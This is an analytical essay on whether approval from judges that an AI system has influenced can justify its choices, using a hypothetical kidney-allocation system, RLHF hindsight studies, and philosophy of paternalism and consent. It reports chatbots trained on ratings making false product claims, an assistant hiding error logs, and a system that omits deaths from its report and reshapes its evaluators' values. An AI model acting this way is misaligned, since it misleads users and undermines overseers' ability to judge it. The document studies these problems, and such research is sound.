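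Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings shown to people before they talked to a persuasive chatbot, including one that described the chatbot's specific motives. But the effect of a warning read once may fade, like that of any other message, and warnings may not work against every kind of influence. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers had warned them about the bias. Hackenburg and colleagues say that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

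The follow-ups also depend on people having an earlier view, which an adult drifts back towards as the effect of a conversation fades. Someone who was 12 when the health service adopted the kidney rule could sit on the panel at 22, having learned most of what she knows about transplants from the system. If she had no opinion about waiting time before she started using the system, a follow-up survey could not show her returning to one.

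## Does it help to wait until the results are known before asking for a verdict?

A panel that meets after ten years can count the transplants and the deaths, but by then the kidney system may have had ten years to influence its judges. The health service could limit that influence by asking for a verdict in the first year, but the panel would then have to rely on forecasts of how many years of life the rule will save, and those forecasts might come from the system itself. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots. When an answer's consequences take time to appear, a rating given during the conversation may be misleading.

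### Judging by results instead of promises

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), tested whether training on approval works better when evaluators see the results before giving their ratings. In their main example, a shopper needs a television with an 8K screen, and only the chatbot knows what each model offers. In ordinary RLHF, she rates the conversation before she finds out what she has bought.

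Her rating then depends on what the paper calls foresight value, which is how well she expects the purchase to turn out. Hindsight value replaces her expectations with a separate prediction from a "world model", an AI model that simulates consequences. If U(s; θ) is the benefit to her when the facts are s and her preferences are θ, then

foresight value = the average of U(s; θ) over the facts as she believes them to be after the conversation,

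hindsight value = the average of U(s; θ) over the facts as the world model predicts them.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot has convinced her that the cheapest television has a 90% chance of being suitable, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chance is 10% in the world model, the hindsight value is −0.8. A bolder claim might raise her confidence to 99% and the foresight value to 0.98, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.8.

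In training, a simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The world model then predicts the result, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing both the conversation and the result. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the chatbot's claims cannot affect the prediction. The chatbot can still influence which television the shopper buys, but not whether that television has an 8K screen. The world model may make mistakes, but they do not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

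Liang and colleagues also calculate how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward for a step can vary by at most w, the later steps can change the comparison between two courses of action by at most γ^(N+1)w/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and w at 1, that limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible 10. The kidney panel would also miss later outcomes, because even after ten years it could not know how long someone who received a kidney in the ninth year would live. It would still rely partly on forecasts.

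### What hindsight changed in the experiments

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each task had 10,000 training examples. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and, in the main experiments, also served as the world model. Each customer had one firm requirement and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features.

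The researchers scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score about 0.77.

When the researchers trained the chatbots on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three tasks. Training on hindsight ratings improved true utility. In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the figures were 0.41 and 0.18. With DPO, another common method, they were 0.95 and −0.51 for immediate ratings, and 0.35 and 0.18 for hindsight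 ratings. Utility under PPO with hindsight was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B acted as its own, less accurate world model.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how training on immediate ratings had changed what Llama-3-8B said about the cheapest product. When the model did not know whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, the share of answers in which it claimed the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the model had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers concluded that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it believed, rather than become confused about the truth.

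*RLHS* also reports a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy a product and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which served as the measure of regret.

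| Chatbot's training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the participants knew the results, they were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. But their first ratings correlated significantly with true utility only if they had used the chatbot trained with hindsight, not the one trained on immediate ratings. Training with hindsight had therefore made even immediate approval more informative. The models were small and the purchases were only part of a five-minute exercise, but this is good evidence that results can correct approval based on false promises.

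### When the judges have come to want something else

The researchers told each participant what she needed and kept that need the same throughout. The formulas also use the same θ for foresight and hindsight. A buyer who still wants an 8K screen can discover that she didn't get one. But if the chatbot had persuaded her that sharpness hardly matters, she could learn exactly what she had bought and still be happy with it.

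Under this method, the evaluator still reads the conversation before giving feedback, so a persuasive chatbot could change what she wants from a television even though it cannot change the predicted result. The experiments could not have shown this effect, because true utility always depended on the requirement the researchers assigned.

The same distinction applies to the kidney panel. Suppose the rule gains 757 years of life for each percentage point drop in older patients' share of kidneys, as in the US modelling, but the system had promised 1,000. One panel still requires at least 900 years per point, while the other has used the app for ten years and requires only 600.

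| Panel's standard | Verdict based on the promise (1,000) | Verdict based on the results (757) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 900 years per point | Approves | Rejects |
| At least 600 years per point | Approves | Approves |

Waiting for the results corrects the first panel's mistake. The second panel approves either way, and more survival data would not change its verdict because the panel already has the right figure. This verdict might look especially trustworthy to the health service because the panel knew all the facts.

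Even false beliefs about facts can survive bad results. Sharma and colleagues describe two groups of about 50 Claude conversations each. In one, people had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant, and often regretted it at once. In the other, people had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions the assistant had endorsed. Some had lost money or damaged relationships by acting on these beliefs, but most still held them. The researchers could not see what anyone thought after the conversation ended, so some people may have changed their minds later. But people may also use a new belief to explain what goes wrong, as a kidney panel might if it had learned to blame every bad result on a shortage of donors.

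### Who tells the panel what happened

The researchers told the television buyer the truth, but the kidney panel would learn the results from reports, summaries and search tools, some of which the system may have written or may control. Ten years of accurate survival data will not help if the panel never sees the data that count against the rule.

A judge can see a true result and still miss what matters, as one of the failures in *RLHS* shows. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only option A was suitable, and the customer chose it. In this version of the training, evaluators learned about the product the customer chose but not about the others. The customer would have found adjustable racks on her new dishwasher and had no reason to complain.

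Liang and colleagues also showed evaluators the facts about every option, which brought satisfaction and true utility closer together. The health service could not do the same for kidneys. It stopped giving priority to waiting time, so nobody can look up how many people would have lived if it had continued. Somebody has to estimate that number, and if the kidney system estimates it, the panel is relying on the system again.

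Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF favours when evaluators see only part of what happened. The evaluator fills in the rest with her own beliefs, so training favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, J_obs, which may differ from its true value, J. If E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates the behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it, then

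J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose the system settles on behaviour that looks better than the best available behaviour but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ deceptive inflation and a lower E⁻ overjustification. Their theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

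They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software. It can hide error messages so that a failed installation leaves a clean log (deceptive inflation), or it can produce a long log that the user would rather not have, just to prove that the installation worked (overjustification). Which one scores better depends on what the user assumes when the log shows no messages. Hiding errors can raise the assistant's score if she seldom suspects hidden errors, and the long log can raise it if she tends to assume that no message means no work. In the same way, a trusting kidney panel could encourage the system to leave out deaths on the waiting list, while a suspicious one could encourage it to make nurses spend time documenting every success.

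Lang and colleagues leave out the case in which a system tells the evaluator how its actions turned out, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing. The kidney system is in a similar position when it writes the annual report. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result so that it covers a system's actions as well as the events around it. They also train a second model to look for deception in the full record. This reduced deception in their tests, but the second model needs a complete record that the first model has not edited.

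Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that even an assistant that shares a person's goals exactly may sometimes do best by showing her less, so leaving something out is not always a sign of bad aims. For example, she might make more mistakes if she saw all the information. A kidney panel could well decide better with a good summary than with 10,000 patient files.

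Emmons and colleagues also show that a person who knows how the assistant chooses what to hide can still form well-calibrated beliefs. She will be less certain, but not systematically misled. If the kidney panel knew that the annual report always leaves out deaths on the waiting list, it could allow for them or ask for the figures. It could not do this if it did not know how the system chose what to report.

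Developers could also try to make this allowance on the evaluator's behalf. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes estimating what the evaluator thinks happened and treating her approval as approval of that. When people approved of the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, training would then reward grasping instead of hovering. Lang and colleagues had already tried a simple version in four small simulations, and in three of them it led to the best behaviour and ordinary RLHF did not. Developers would need a good model of what the evaluator believes, and even then her feedback might fit several different sets of values.

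This correction would not help with the panel that wants only 600 years per point, because that panel's beliefs about what happened are accurate. Lang and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues, assume that the evaluator's values stay fixed.

### How long to wait

Waiting helps most when the dispute is about what will happen, as it largely was over the 1954 kidney transplant, and when someone other than the system records the results. Once the health service has most of the results it needs, further delay adds little information but gives the system more time to influence the panel.

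The effect of a longer wait depends on whether the influence fades. In the earlier example of monthly conversations, if 82% of each effect survives from month to month, the total reaches about 5.0 points after one year and soon levels off, so a panel in year ten would be hardly more influenced than one in year two. But if another 0.1 points from each conversation never faded, that part would add 6 points after five years and 12 after ten. The experiments on moral judgments were too short to show which is more realistic. A longer wait also means that more panel members will have grown up with the system.

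Simulated hindsight could avoid the wait. The health service could show today's public a forecast of the rule's results over ten years and ask for a verdict now, before the app has time to change what people value. The forecast would have to come from a source the kidney system does not control, and it could be wrong in ways that real results would not be. The judges would also be today's public, whose possible moral mistakes were the reason for deferring the verdict.

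## Can later approval justify a choice that helped to cause the approval?

Philosophers have discussed a problem like the kidney panel's in debates about paternalism, which means interfering with someone for her own good. For example, parents make their daughter practise the piano, and as an adult she is glad they did. But she might care little about music if they had let her stop, so the practice helped to cause the gladness that seems to justify it. If her gladness still counts in her parents' favour, the health service could argue that the panel's approval counts in favour of the kidney rule, even though ten years with the system helped to cause that approval.

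### The parents' wager

Gerald Dworkin (1972) argued in *Paternalism* that parents may restrict a child because she cannot yet weigh her own interests, but that her later views limit what they may do. He described a restriction as a "wager" that she will eventually recognise its wisdom, even if she does not welcome it now. He did not extend the wager to adults. For them, he asked which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own ignorance and weakness.

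Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based a general account of when paternalism is justified on actual consent. According to the notes to Van De Veer (1979), *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, her condition allows consent to come before or after the interference. It also covers someone who has not consented but would if asked, or if they learned some relevant fact. John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge fits this well. If an officer has no time to warn him and grabs him instead, the man will probably consent once he learns the bridge is unsafe.

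Carter saw that an interferer could also produce the consent. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), she argued that consent is enough to justify an interference unless the interferer gained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or it results from missing information or a logical error. The exception for missing information would cover a panel that approved of the kidney rule because the annual report left out deaths on the waiting list. The exception for warping rules out consent produced by brainwashing, but piano lessons change preferences too, so the exception needs a way to tell which changes count as warping.

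### Whether consent can come afterwards

Van De Veer objected that a person keeps a right until she gives it up, so if somebody interferes with her on Monday and she consents on Friday, she still had the right on Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, quotes him as finding it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove an earlier right. In a 1986 book, Van De Veer added that if later consent could justify interference, the morality of the interference would depend on chance, because lightning might strike the person before she consents.

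Tziporah Kasachkoff raised further objections in 1994. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) reports one of her examples, that an owner who later approves of a theft does not turn it into a loan. Rights let people control what others do to them, and Gunderson argues that rights would give little protection if everyone had to wait and see whether consent arrived. Kasachkoff also asked what happens when someone comes to appreciate an interference and later regrets it, and whether there is any limit to how often she may change her mind. A kidney panel's approval could lapse in the same way, as some Americans' acceptance of gay and lesbian relations did after 2022.

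Chwang looks for the same difficulty in advance consent. Someone could forge a patient's consent form without the surgeon's knowledge. If the morality of an act depends on what actually happened, the surgeon lacked valid consent through bad luck. If it depends on what she had good reason to believe, she acted permissibly, but so did anyone who had good reason to expect consent later. The lightning objection works only if it judges later consent by one standard and advance consent by the other. Patients also change their minds before operations, and their latest opinion does not always carry the most weight, since a patient might refuse while sober and then agree while drunk.

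He also argues that the critics confuse consent with gratitude. Van De Veer imagined a gang that knocks you out, which keeps you off a plane that later explodes. You would be glad to have missed the flight, but you could still think the gang wronged you and demand compensation. For Chwang, consenting is closer to not minding, which here means giving up any claim to compensation. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked his permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the citation but did not mind it, and he counts this as consent.

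Chwang treats brainwashing in the same way. A scientist could brainwash someone into agreeing to an operation before it happens, and that consent would be worthless, but nobody concludes that advance consent never counts. Whether consent counts depends on how it came about, not when. If the victim had an opinion before the brainwashing, it should count for more than the one the scientist gave her. Children who grow up in a cult, or in an ordinary family, have no earlier view to appeal to. For these cases, Chwang suggests legitimate causes work through a person's rational faculties, while brainwashing bypasses them. He admits he leaves the details "nebulous".

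This is a good answer to the claim that consent must always come first, but it overlooks a practical difference. When consent is required first, a refusal prevents the act, but someone who relies on later consent has already acted and can keep influencing the other person until they agree. The kidney system would have ten years to do this.

Even if Chwang is right, the panel cannot give the kind of consent he defends. The patients who died waiting have the strongest complaint against the kidney rule, and panel members have no authority to drop that complaint for them. Not minding a rule is also different from thinking it right, and the health service wants evidence that its rule was right.

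An interference can also be justified without later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers the case where the man at the bridge condemns the officer who grabbed him. His objection makes it wrong to grab him again, but the first interference was still justified if the officer could not have known that he would object. Similarly, a panel's rejection of the kidney rule might oblige the health service to drop it without showing that trying it was unreasonable.

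### An upbringing that creates the adult who approves of it

Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" concerns people who had no earlier opinion, the group Chwang found hardest. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg thought children have some adult rights "in trust". Someone who cut off an infant's legs would violate her future right to walk, even though she cannot walk yet. Similarly, parents can violate a child's right to choose her own way of life years before she can choose one. Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

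One case he discussed was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. An Amish woman who left school at 14 may be content on her farm and sincerely approve of her upbringing. Had she stayed at school and become an engineer, she might have approved of that just as sincerely. Her approval therefore cannot show whether her parents respected her right to an open future. Under the open-future argument, that depends on what she could have chosen when she grew up.

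No upbringing can keep every option open, since a child who practises the violin for three hours a day has less time for languages. Feinberg replied that parents should work with a child's natural tendencies, so that the adult develops partly from traits the parents did not create. This advice is more useful for a musical or shy child than for the future panel member who was 12 when the health service adopted its rule, because nobody is born with a tendency to favour years of life over waiting time. The system could still keep her future open in a weaker sense, by making sure she heard both sides well argued before she formed a view.

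Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses the much worse upbringing of an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown once said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but Howard thinks he was plainly not justified. The injury took away most of the boy's other options, so he may have come to value the life he had because he had no other, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Even if the father loved being a clown, he could have seen that his son's approval might only be a way of coping.

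People could adapt to living under a kidney rule much as they could to having their legs broken, though the two experiences are very different. If there is no prospect of going back to allocating kidneys by waiting time, a patient may find it easier to decide that the rule is fair than to keep resenting it.

### Why "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that predictable gladness about a choice can mislead even when it doesn't rest on ignorance, coercion or poor reasoning. She starts with an ordinary case in which the reasoning works. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow. This is good evidence that she should work, because she should work and will be glad for the same reason, which is that working is better.

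Harman then considers a 14-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has the child, she will love him and be glad she had him. Her gladness will be reasonable and will not depend on any false belief, but Harman thinks it would be a bad reason to conceive at 14. The gladness will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, and she does not yet have a child to love. If she waits, she will probably be just as glad to have had a different child in her twenties.

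Harman uses cases like this to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to the principle, someone should prefer a thing now if she reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference for it later, when she will be at least as well placed to judge. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, since beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change in the meantime. But what it is reasonable to prefer changes as people form new attachments and develop different characters.

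Stronger gladness afterwards does not justify the choice either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just managing. If she has a fifth child, the family will be considerably worse off, but she will love the child and be intensely glad she had it. If she does not, she will be mildly glad she was prudent. The difference in intensity does not show that she should have the child. Similarly, if one kidney rule would get 95% approval and the other 70%, the higher approval would not by itself show which rule was better.

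Harman's argument applies most directly to people who owe something to the rule. A panel member whose sister is alive because of it has good reason to be glad that the health service adopted it, whether or not it was the right rule. Other members may have made plans that depend on younger patients having priority. The health service could object that it asked the panel for a moral judgment, which may be more like a belief than a preference. The principle for beliefs would then apply, but only if the panel is at least as well placed to judge as people are now, and the AI system's influence puts that in doubt.

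Howard agrees with Harman that predictable gladness isn't enough to justify a choice, but thinks Harman gives the wrong reason. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one possible future, when a parent should also ask how the child would feel if the parent had chosen differently. The child's future attitudes support a choice if she would reasonably be glad of it and reasonably regret the alternative, but they can't decide the matter if she would be glad either way. Howard thinks parents are in this second position when deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some access to sound. Harman and Howard disagree about whether deafness makes a life worse, but Howard's comparison does not depend on who is right.

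### Five tests and three kidney systems

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays on AI alignment, starts from the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. It concludes that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The kidney system could avoid causing illegitimate changes by keeping the public's values as they were when it started, but this would also prevent legitimate changes and preserve any mistakes the public was making.

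The health service would need a test to tell the two kinds of change apart, and Chwang left that test unspecified. The debates about paternalism and manipulation suggest five candidates, which give different results for three ways the kidney system might win people over.

- *Published arguments.* The system publishes its case for the rule along with all its data, and critics reply in the same newspapers and journals.
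- *Tailored conversation.* The system talks to each user privately for ten years. Everything it tells her is true, but it picks whichever argument has worked best on people like her, and it never makes the case for waiting one's turn.
- *Selective reporting.* The system's annual report gives accurate figures for the years of life gained and leaves out the older patients who died waiting.

Most people would trust a verdict more if it followed the published arguments than if it followed either of the others. A good test should therefore pass the published arguments and fail the other two, but none of the five tests does this reliably.

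| Test | Published arguments | Tailored conversation | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked through reasons | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It was open | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| People could resist or reverse it | Pass | Pass at first, then unclear | Depends on surviving records |
| Their earlier selves endorsed the process | Pass | Depends on how the system described it | Fail |
| It would not have worked for the opposite choice | Probable pass | Probable fail | Fail |

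### Reasons and openness

Chwang suggests that legitimate influence works through a person's rational faculties. This test excludes hypnosis and drugs, but all three kidney systems pass it. Someone who hears a true and relevant argument in a private conversation can think about it carefully before she agrees, and a reader of the annual report can reason faultlessly from the figures it gives her.

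Harman and Howard would both add that the person needs good information. Harman does not trust gladness that results from misleading evidence, and Howard requires adequate knowledge of the situation. The selective report fails this requirement. The tailored conversations may fail it too, but someone would have to decide how much of the opposing case a user needs to hear. It is also hard to know whether an argument persuaded someone, since people followed ChatGPT's advice on the runaway trolley about as readily when it came without an argument.

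A sound education can also fail the reasons test. Children learn to share long before they can follow an argument for sharing. A panel member who spent a month on a dialysis ward might come to care more about waiting because of what she saw there, without hearing an argument for it. Many people would think the month had made her a better judge.

The test could instead be whether a person can give good reasons for her values now, however she acquired them. Howard takes this view of an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. Rawls thought the patient's later approval was irrelevant. Howard replies that all values have some cause, and that the approval might count if the patient had developed her new values over time and could defend them independently. But after ten years of tailored conversation, a user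 could probably defend the kidney rule well because the system would have taught her how.

The three systems are easier to tell apart by how open they are. Anyone can see who wrote the published arguments and for what purpose, but users of the app do not know how it picks its arguments, and readers of the report do not know what it leaves out.

Disclosure would help more with the report than with the conversations, because a panel that knows what is missing can ask for it. A notice in the app could tell users that the system favours the rule and picks arguments to suit each of them, but a user still could not tell which of her ideas about fairness had come from the system. The evidence on warnings and AI labels also suggests that people can still be persuaded after reading them. A health service could therefore add the notice, pass the openness test and persuade nearly as many people as before.

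Good teaching sometimes involves hiding the purpose of a lesson. A teacher may argue for a view she thinks is false, without saying so, to see whether her pupils can find the flaw. If she announced this at the start, they would learn less. Parents who read a four-year-old stories about kindness rarely explain what the stories are meant to do.

### Resistance and the earlier self

Dworkin was especially concerned about decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse. He thought people could reasonably want protection from them, particularly when they would destroy someone's ability to make reasoned choices later. One could likewise judge influence by whether the person was able to resist it or could undo it afterwards.

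Anyone can ignore a published argument. A user can also close the app during any conversation, though this is harder if she needs it to manage her treatment. After ten years, she can still reconsider but may not want to, because she would judge the question by the standard she learned from the system. Panel members misled by selective reporting can correct their beliefs in an afternoon if complete records survive and someone reads them aloud, but they can't if the system kept no record of the deaths.

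Some good influences are practically irreversible. A person who has learned to read cannot look at a road sign and see only shapes. Someone who learned from Frederick Douglass's book what slavery did to people could hardly go back to thinking slavery harmless, and nobody would count that against the book.

Gunderson's work on genetic engineering suggests a standard that would explain the difference. Gunderson argues that it makes no sense to rely on the consent of people who do not exist yet, and that it is better to ask whether a change strengthens their moral agency. This includes the ability to notice what is morally relevant, respond to it with feeling and justify what they do. Douglass's book strengthened these abilities in its readers, while an app that taught people to overlook those who are waiting would weaken them. But ten years of tailored conversation could make a user better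 at moral argument in general and less responsive to one side of this question.

Another way to limit influence is to give authority to the earlier self. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. The men were right to obey the earlier order. Alice wanted the same kind of protection when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

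Most people would agree in advance to a public debate about kidneys, but hardly anyone would agree to a report that hid some of the deaths. Whether users would have agreed to the tailored conversations depends on how the service was described to them. In the first year, many might have signed up for help thinking through difficult medical questions. Far fewer would have signed up to be persuaded to accept the kidney rule, although both descriptions could be accurate.

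The test also lets people veto their own moral improvement. In the 1960s, many Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage might have refused any process they expected to change their minds. Giving today's public a veto would bring back the problem that the delayed verdict was meant to solve. The test also does little for the panel member who was 12 when the rule began, because she had no earlier view to protect.

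People can also endorse a process too easily. A recruit may join a cult gladly and ask its leaders to rid him of his doubts. If they succeed, he will have endorsed the process beforehand, but his new convictions give an outsider no evidence about whether the cult's teachings are true.

### The opposite-choice test

Howard's comparison of possible futures also suggests asking whether the system would have won approval for the opposite rule if it had adopted that rule and defended it by the same means. If so, the approval came more from the means than from the rule.

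In its simplest form, this test is unfair to the kidney rule because the public preferred waiting time from the start. A system that defended waiting time would have won approval without persuading anyone. A fairer comparison also reverses the public's starting preference, to see whether the same means would have moved people who favoured years of life just as far towards waiting time.

Selective reporting clearly fails. A system that defended waiting time could have published the number of older patients who lived to receive a kidney and left out the years of life that younger patients lost. Tailored conversation probably fails too, because a system that can find the argument most likely to move each user can find one for either rule. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots, for example, moved people towards opposing moral theories. Published arguments are more likely to pass, because critics can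 answer them, and their replies should damage a weak case more than a strong one. But a system with much greater skill than its critics might win a public debate on either side.

The great advantage of this test is that people can use it without knowing which rule is right. If two rules cannot both be right, and the same means would win approval for either, then those means would win approval for at least one wrong rule. The test therefore bears directly on whether a verdict was earned or manufactured.

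The test's result depends heavily on how broadly the means are described. Suppose a science teacher convinces her class that vaccines prevent disease. If her means were "lessons from a trusted adult", they would also have worked for the opposite conclusion, so a sound education would fail the test. A narrow description can let a manipulator pass. If the kidney system's means were "reporting the years of life gained by the rule", it could not have used them to defend a rule based on waiting time, so it would pass.

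One solution is to describe the means as a general policy that does not mention the conclusion. The system's policy was to report whatever favoured the rule in force, which would work for either rule. The teacher's policy was to show her pupils the evidence and let them question it. Her policy should not convince many of them that vaccines cause the diseases they prevent. People could still disagree about which policy a system was following, especially if it never stated one.

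Some manipulation passes the opposite-choice test even with a fair description. Suppose the tailored conversations worked by encouraging younger users to resent older people as a burden. The same resentment would not have won support for a rule that helps older people, so the influence would pass, even though the approval came from prejudice. Reversing the starting point would not expose the prejudice, because it would still favour the same side. A test of reasons might expose it, if someone could show that the resentment had no basis.

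Legitimate influence can also fail the test. A country could drive on the left or on the right, and a good information campaign would win acceptance for either. Two kidney rules might likewise both be defensible. If honest explanation would lead the public to accept whichever one the health service adopted, failing the test would show only that the public's acceptance cannot establish which rule is better, not that anyone had been manipulated. In the same way, a child's gladness cannot settle the implant decision if she would be glad either way.

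### Fair treatment and good evidence

The tests conflict partly because they assess different things. Openness, the chance to resist and the earlier self's endorsement mainly concern whether people were treated fairly. The opposite-choice test concerns whether their approval is evidence that the choice was right. The reasons test covers both, since bypassing someone's judgment usually wrongs her and makes her verdict less informative.

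An influence can be unfair and still improve the verdict. Suppose an employee secretly replaces the slanted tables in the annual report with complete and accurate ones. The panel never agreed to the change, so members might object if they found out. But their verdict would be better evidence than one based on the original report.

People can also be treated fairly and still give approval that is no evidence for the choice. Suppose every adult in the country knowingly signs up for ten years of conversations designed to win support for the kidney rule. The system explains its methods, tells no lies and lets anyone leave at any time. Few people could complain about their treatment. But if the same conversations could have persuaded the same people to favour waiting time instead, their approval would give the health service no reason to think it had chosen the better rule.

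Howard argues that anyone who defends a decision by predicting that another person will be glad of it must point to something else about the situation that the gladness is evidence of. For the kidney system, this would require evidence that the panel's approval depended on the merits of the rule, and a record of signed consent forms would not be enough.

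## Does it matter whether moral truth depends on what people judge?

When we ask whether the panel's approval is evidence for the kidney rule, we assume that the rule is right or wrong whatever the panel thinks. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they think people's attitudes make moral claims true. If they are correct, a system that changes the panel's attitudes might also change whether its rule is right.

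Suppose the system has won the public over through tailored conversations, and the panel then sees complete and accurate figures from an independent source and sincerely approves of the system's rule. Whether the rule was right depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

### If moral truth does not depend on attitudes

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes towards them. Russ Shafer-Landau calls this "stance-independence", and David Enoch calls his version "robust realism". Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example that Hitler was morally depraved. The truth of this claim depends partly on Hitler's own attitudes, since it would have been false if he had valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, realists think the claim is true whatever he or anyone else thinks of it,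 even after reflection.

For a realist, the panel's approval cannot make the kidney rule right. If the system would have won approval whether or not the rule was right, the approval is not evidence that it was right.

The ten years of conversation could still matter to a realist in another way. The rule may be bad partly because of how it feels to lose one's place after waiting six years. If the app leads older patients to mind this less, the rule hurts them less, so the panel is judging different circumstances. But this would remove only one of their complaints. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy how it feels. The feeling no longer gives him a reason to let the leg heal, but he still needs to walk. Similarly, an older patient who no longer resents the rule may still die without a kidney.

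Enoch and Shafer-Landau are non-naturalists, who think moral facts are not natural facts. Non-naturalists usually hold that moral facts cause nothing. If they are right, a panel that has gone wrong is harder to correct. If the system exaggerated how long patients live after a transplant, patients would still die at the true rate, and somebody could notice. But if the rule is wrong, its wrongness has no effect of its own that anyone could notice. Mathematical facts are usually thought to cause nothing either, but a reader can still find the faulty step in a bad proof.

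Naturalist realists think moral facts are natural facts that have effects. If unfair rules tend to provoke protests, for example, protests might eventually reveal that the kidney rule is unfair. But the system could calm the protesters, and the panel would still have to use values the system had shaped to decide which natural facts are the moral ones.

### Evolution shaped the judges first

Street argues that realists face a similar problem even without an AI system, because natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who felt this way probably left more descendants. Street considers the evolutionary details speculative but thinks the outline is secure enough to create a dilemma for realists.

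If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, the values it shaped might match that truth by luck but probably would not, just as a boat drifting with the wind and tides probably would not reach Bermuda. Careful reflection would not correct those values, because people can test their values only against other values, which evolution has also shaped.

A realist could reply that natural selection favoured people who recognised moral truths. Street thinks it is simpler to say that people who valued their children looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not the value was correct. This explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

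The same argument can apply to anything that has shaped enough of people's values, if something other than moral truth best explains its effects. If the kidney system could have won people over to either rule, moral truth does not explain why they favour this one. It is less clear how much of their morality the system has influenced. Panel members who learned elsewhere to care about need and equal treatment can use those values to question their view of the rule.

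The argument makes it harder for a realist to condemn manufactured verdicts, because it also casts doubt on verdicts that no AI system has influenced. The earlier illustration assumed that a panel the system had not shaped would approve far more right rules than wrong ones. If evolution pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth, a realist has no reason to expect this. The panel's approval would then be worthless as evidence even without the system's influence, so the system could not spoil it.

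Realists have replied in several ways. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed. Enoch argues that natural selection led people to value survival and what promotes it, and that survival is generally good, so evolved values roughly match the moral truth even though that truth did not cause them. Critics object that Enoch's explanation of moral knowledge needs to assume a moral claim, that survival is good.

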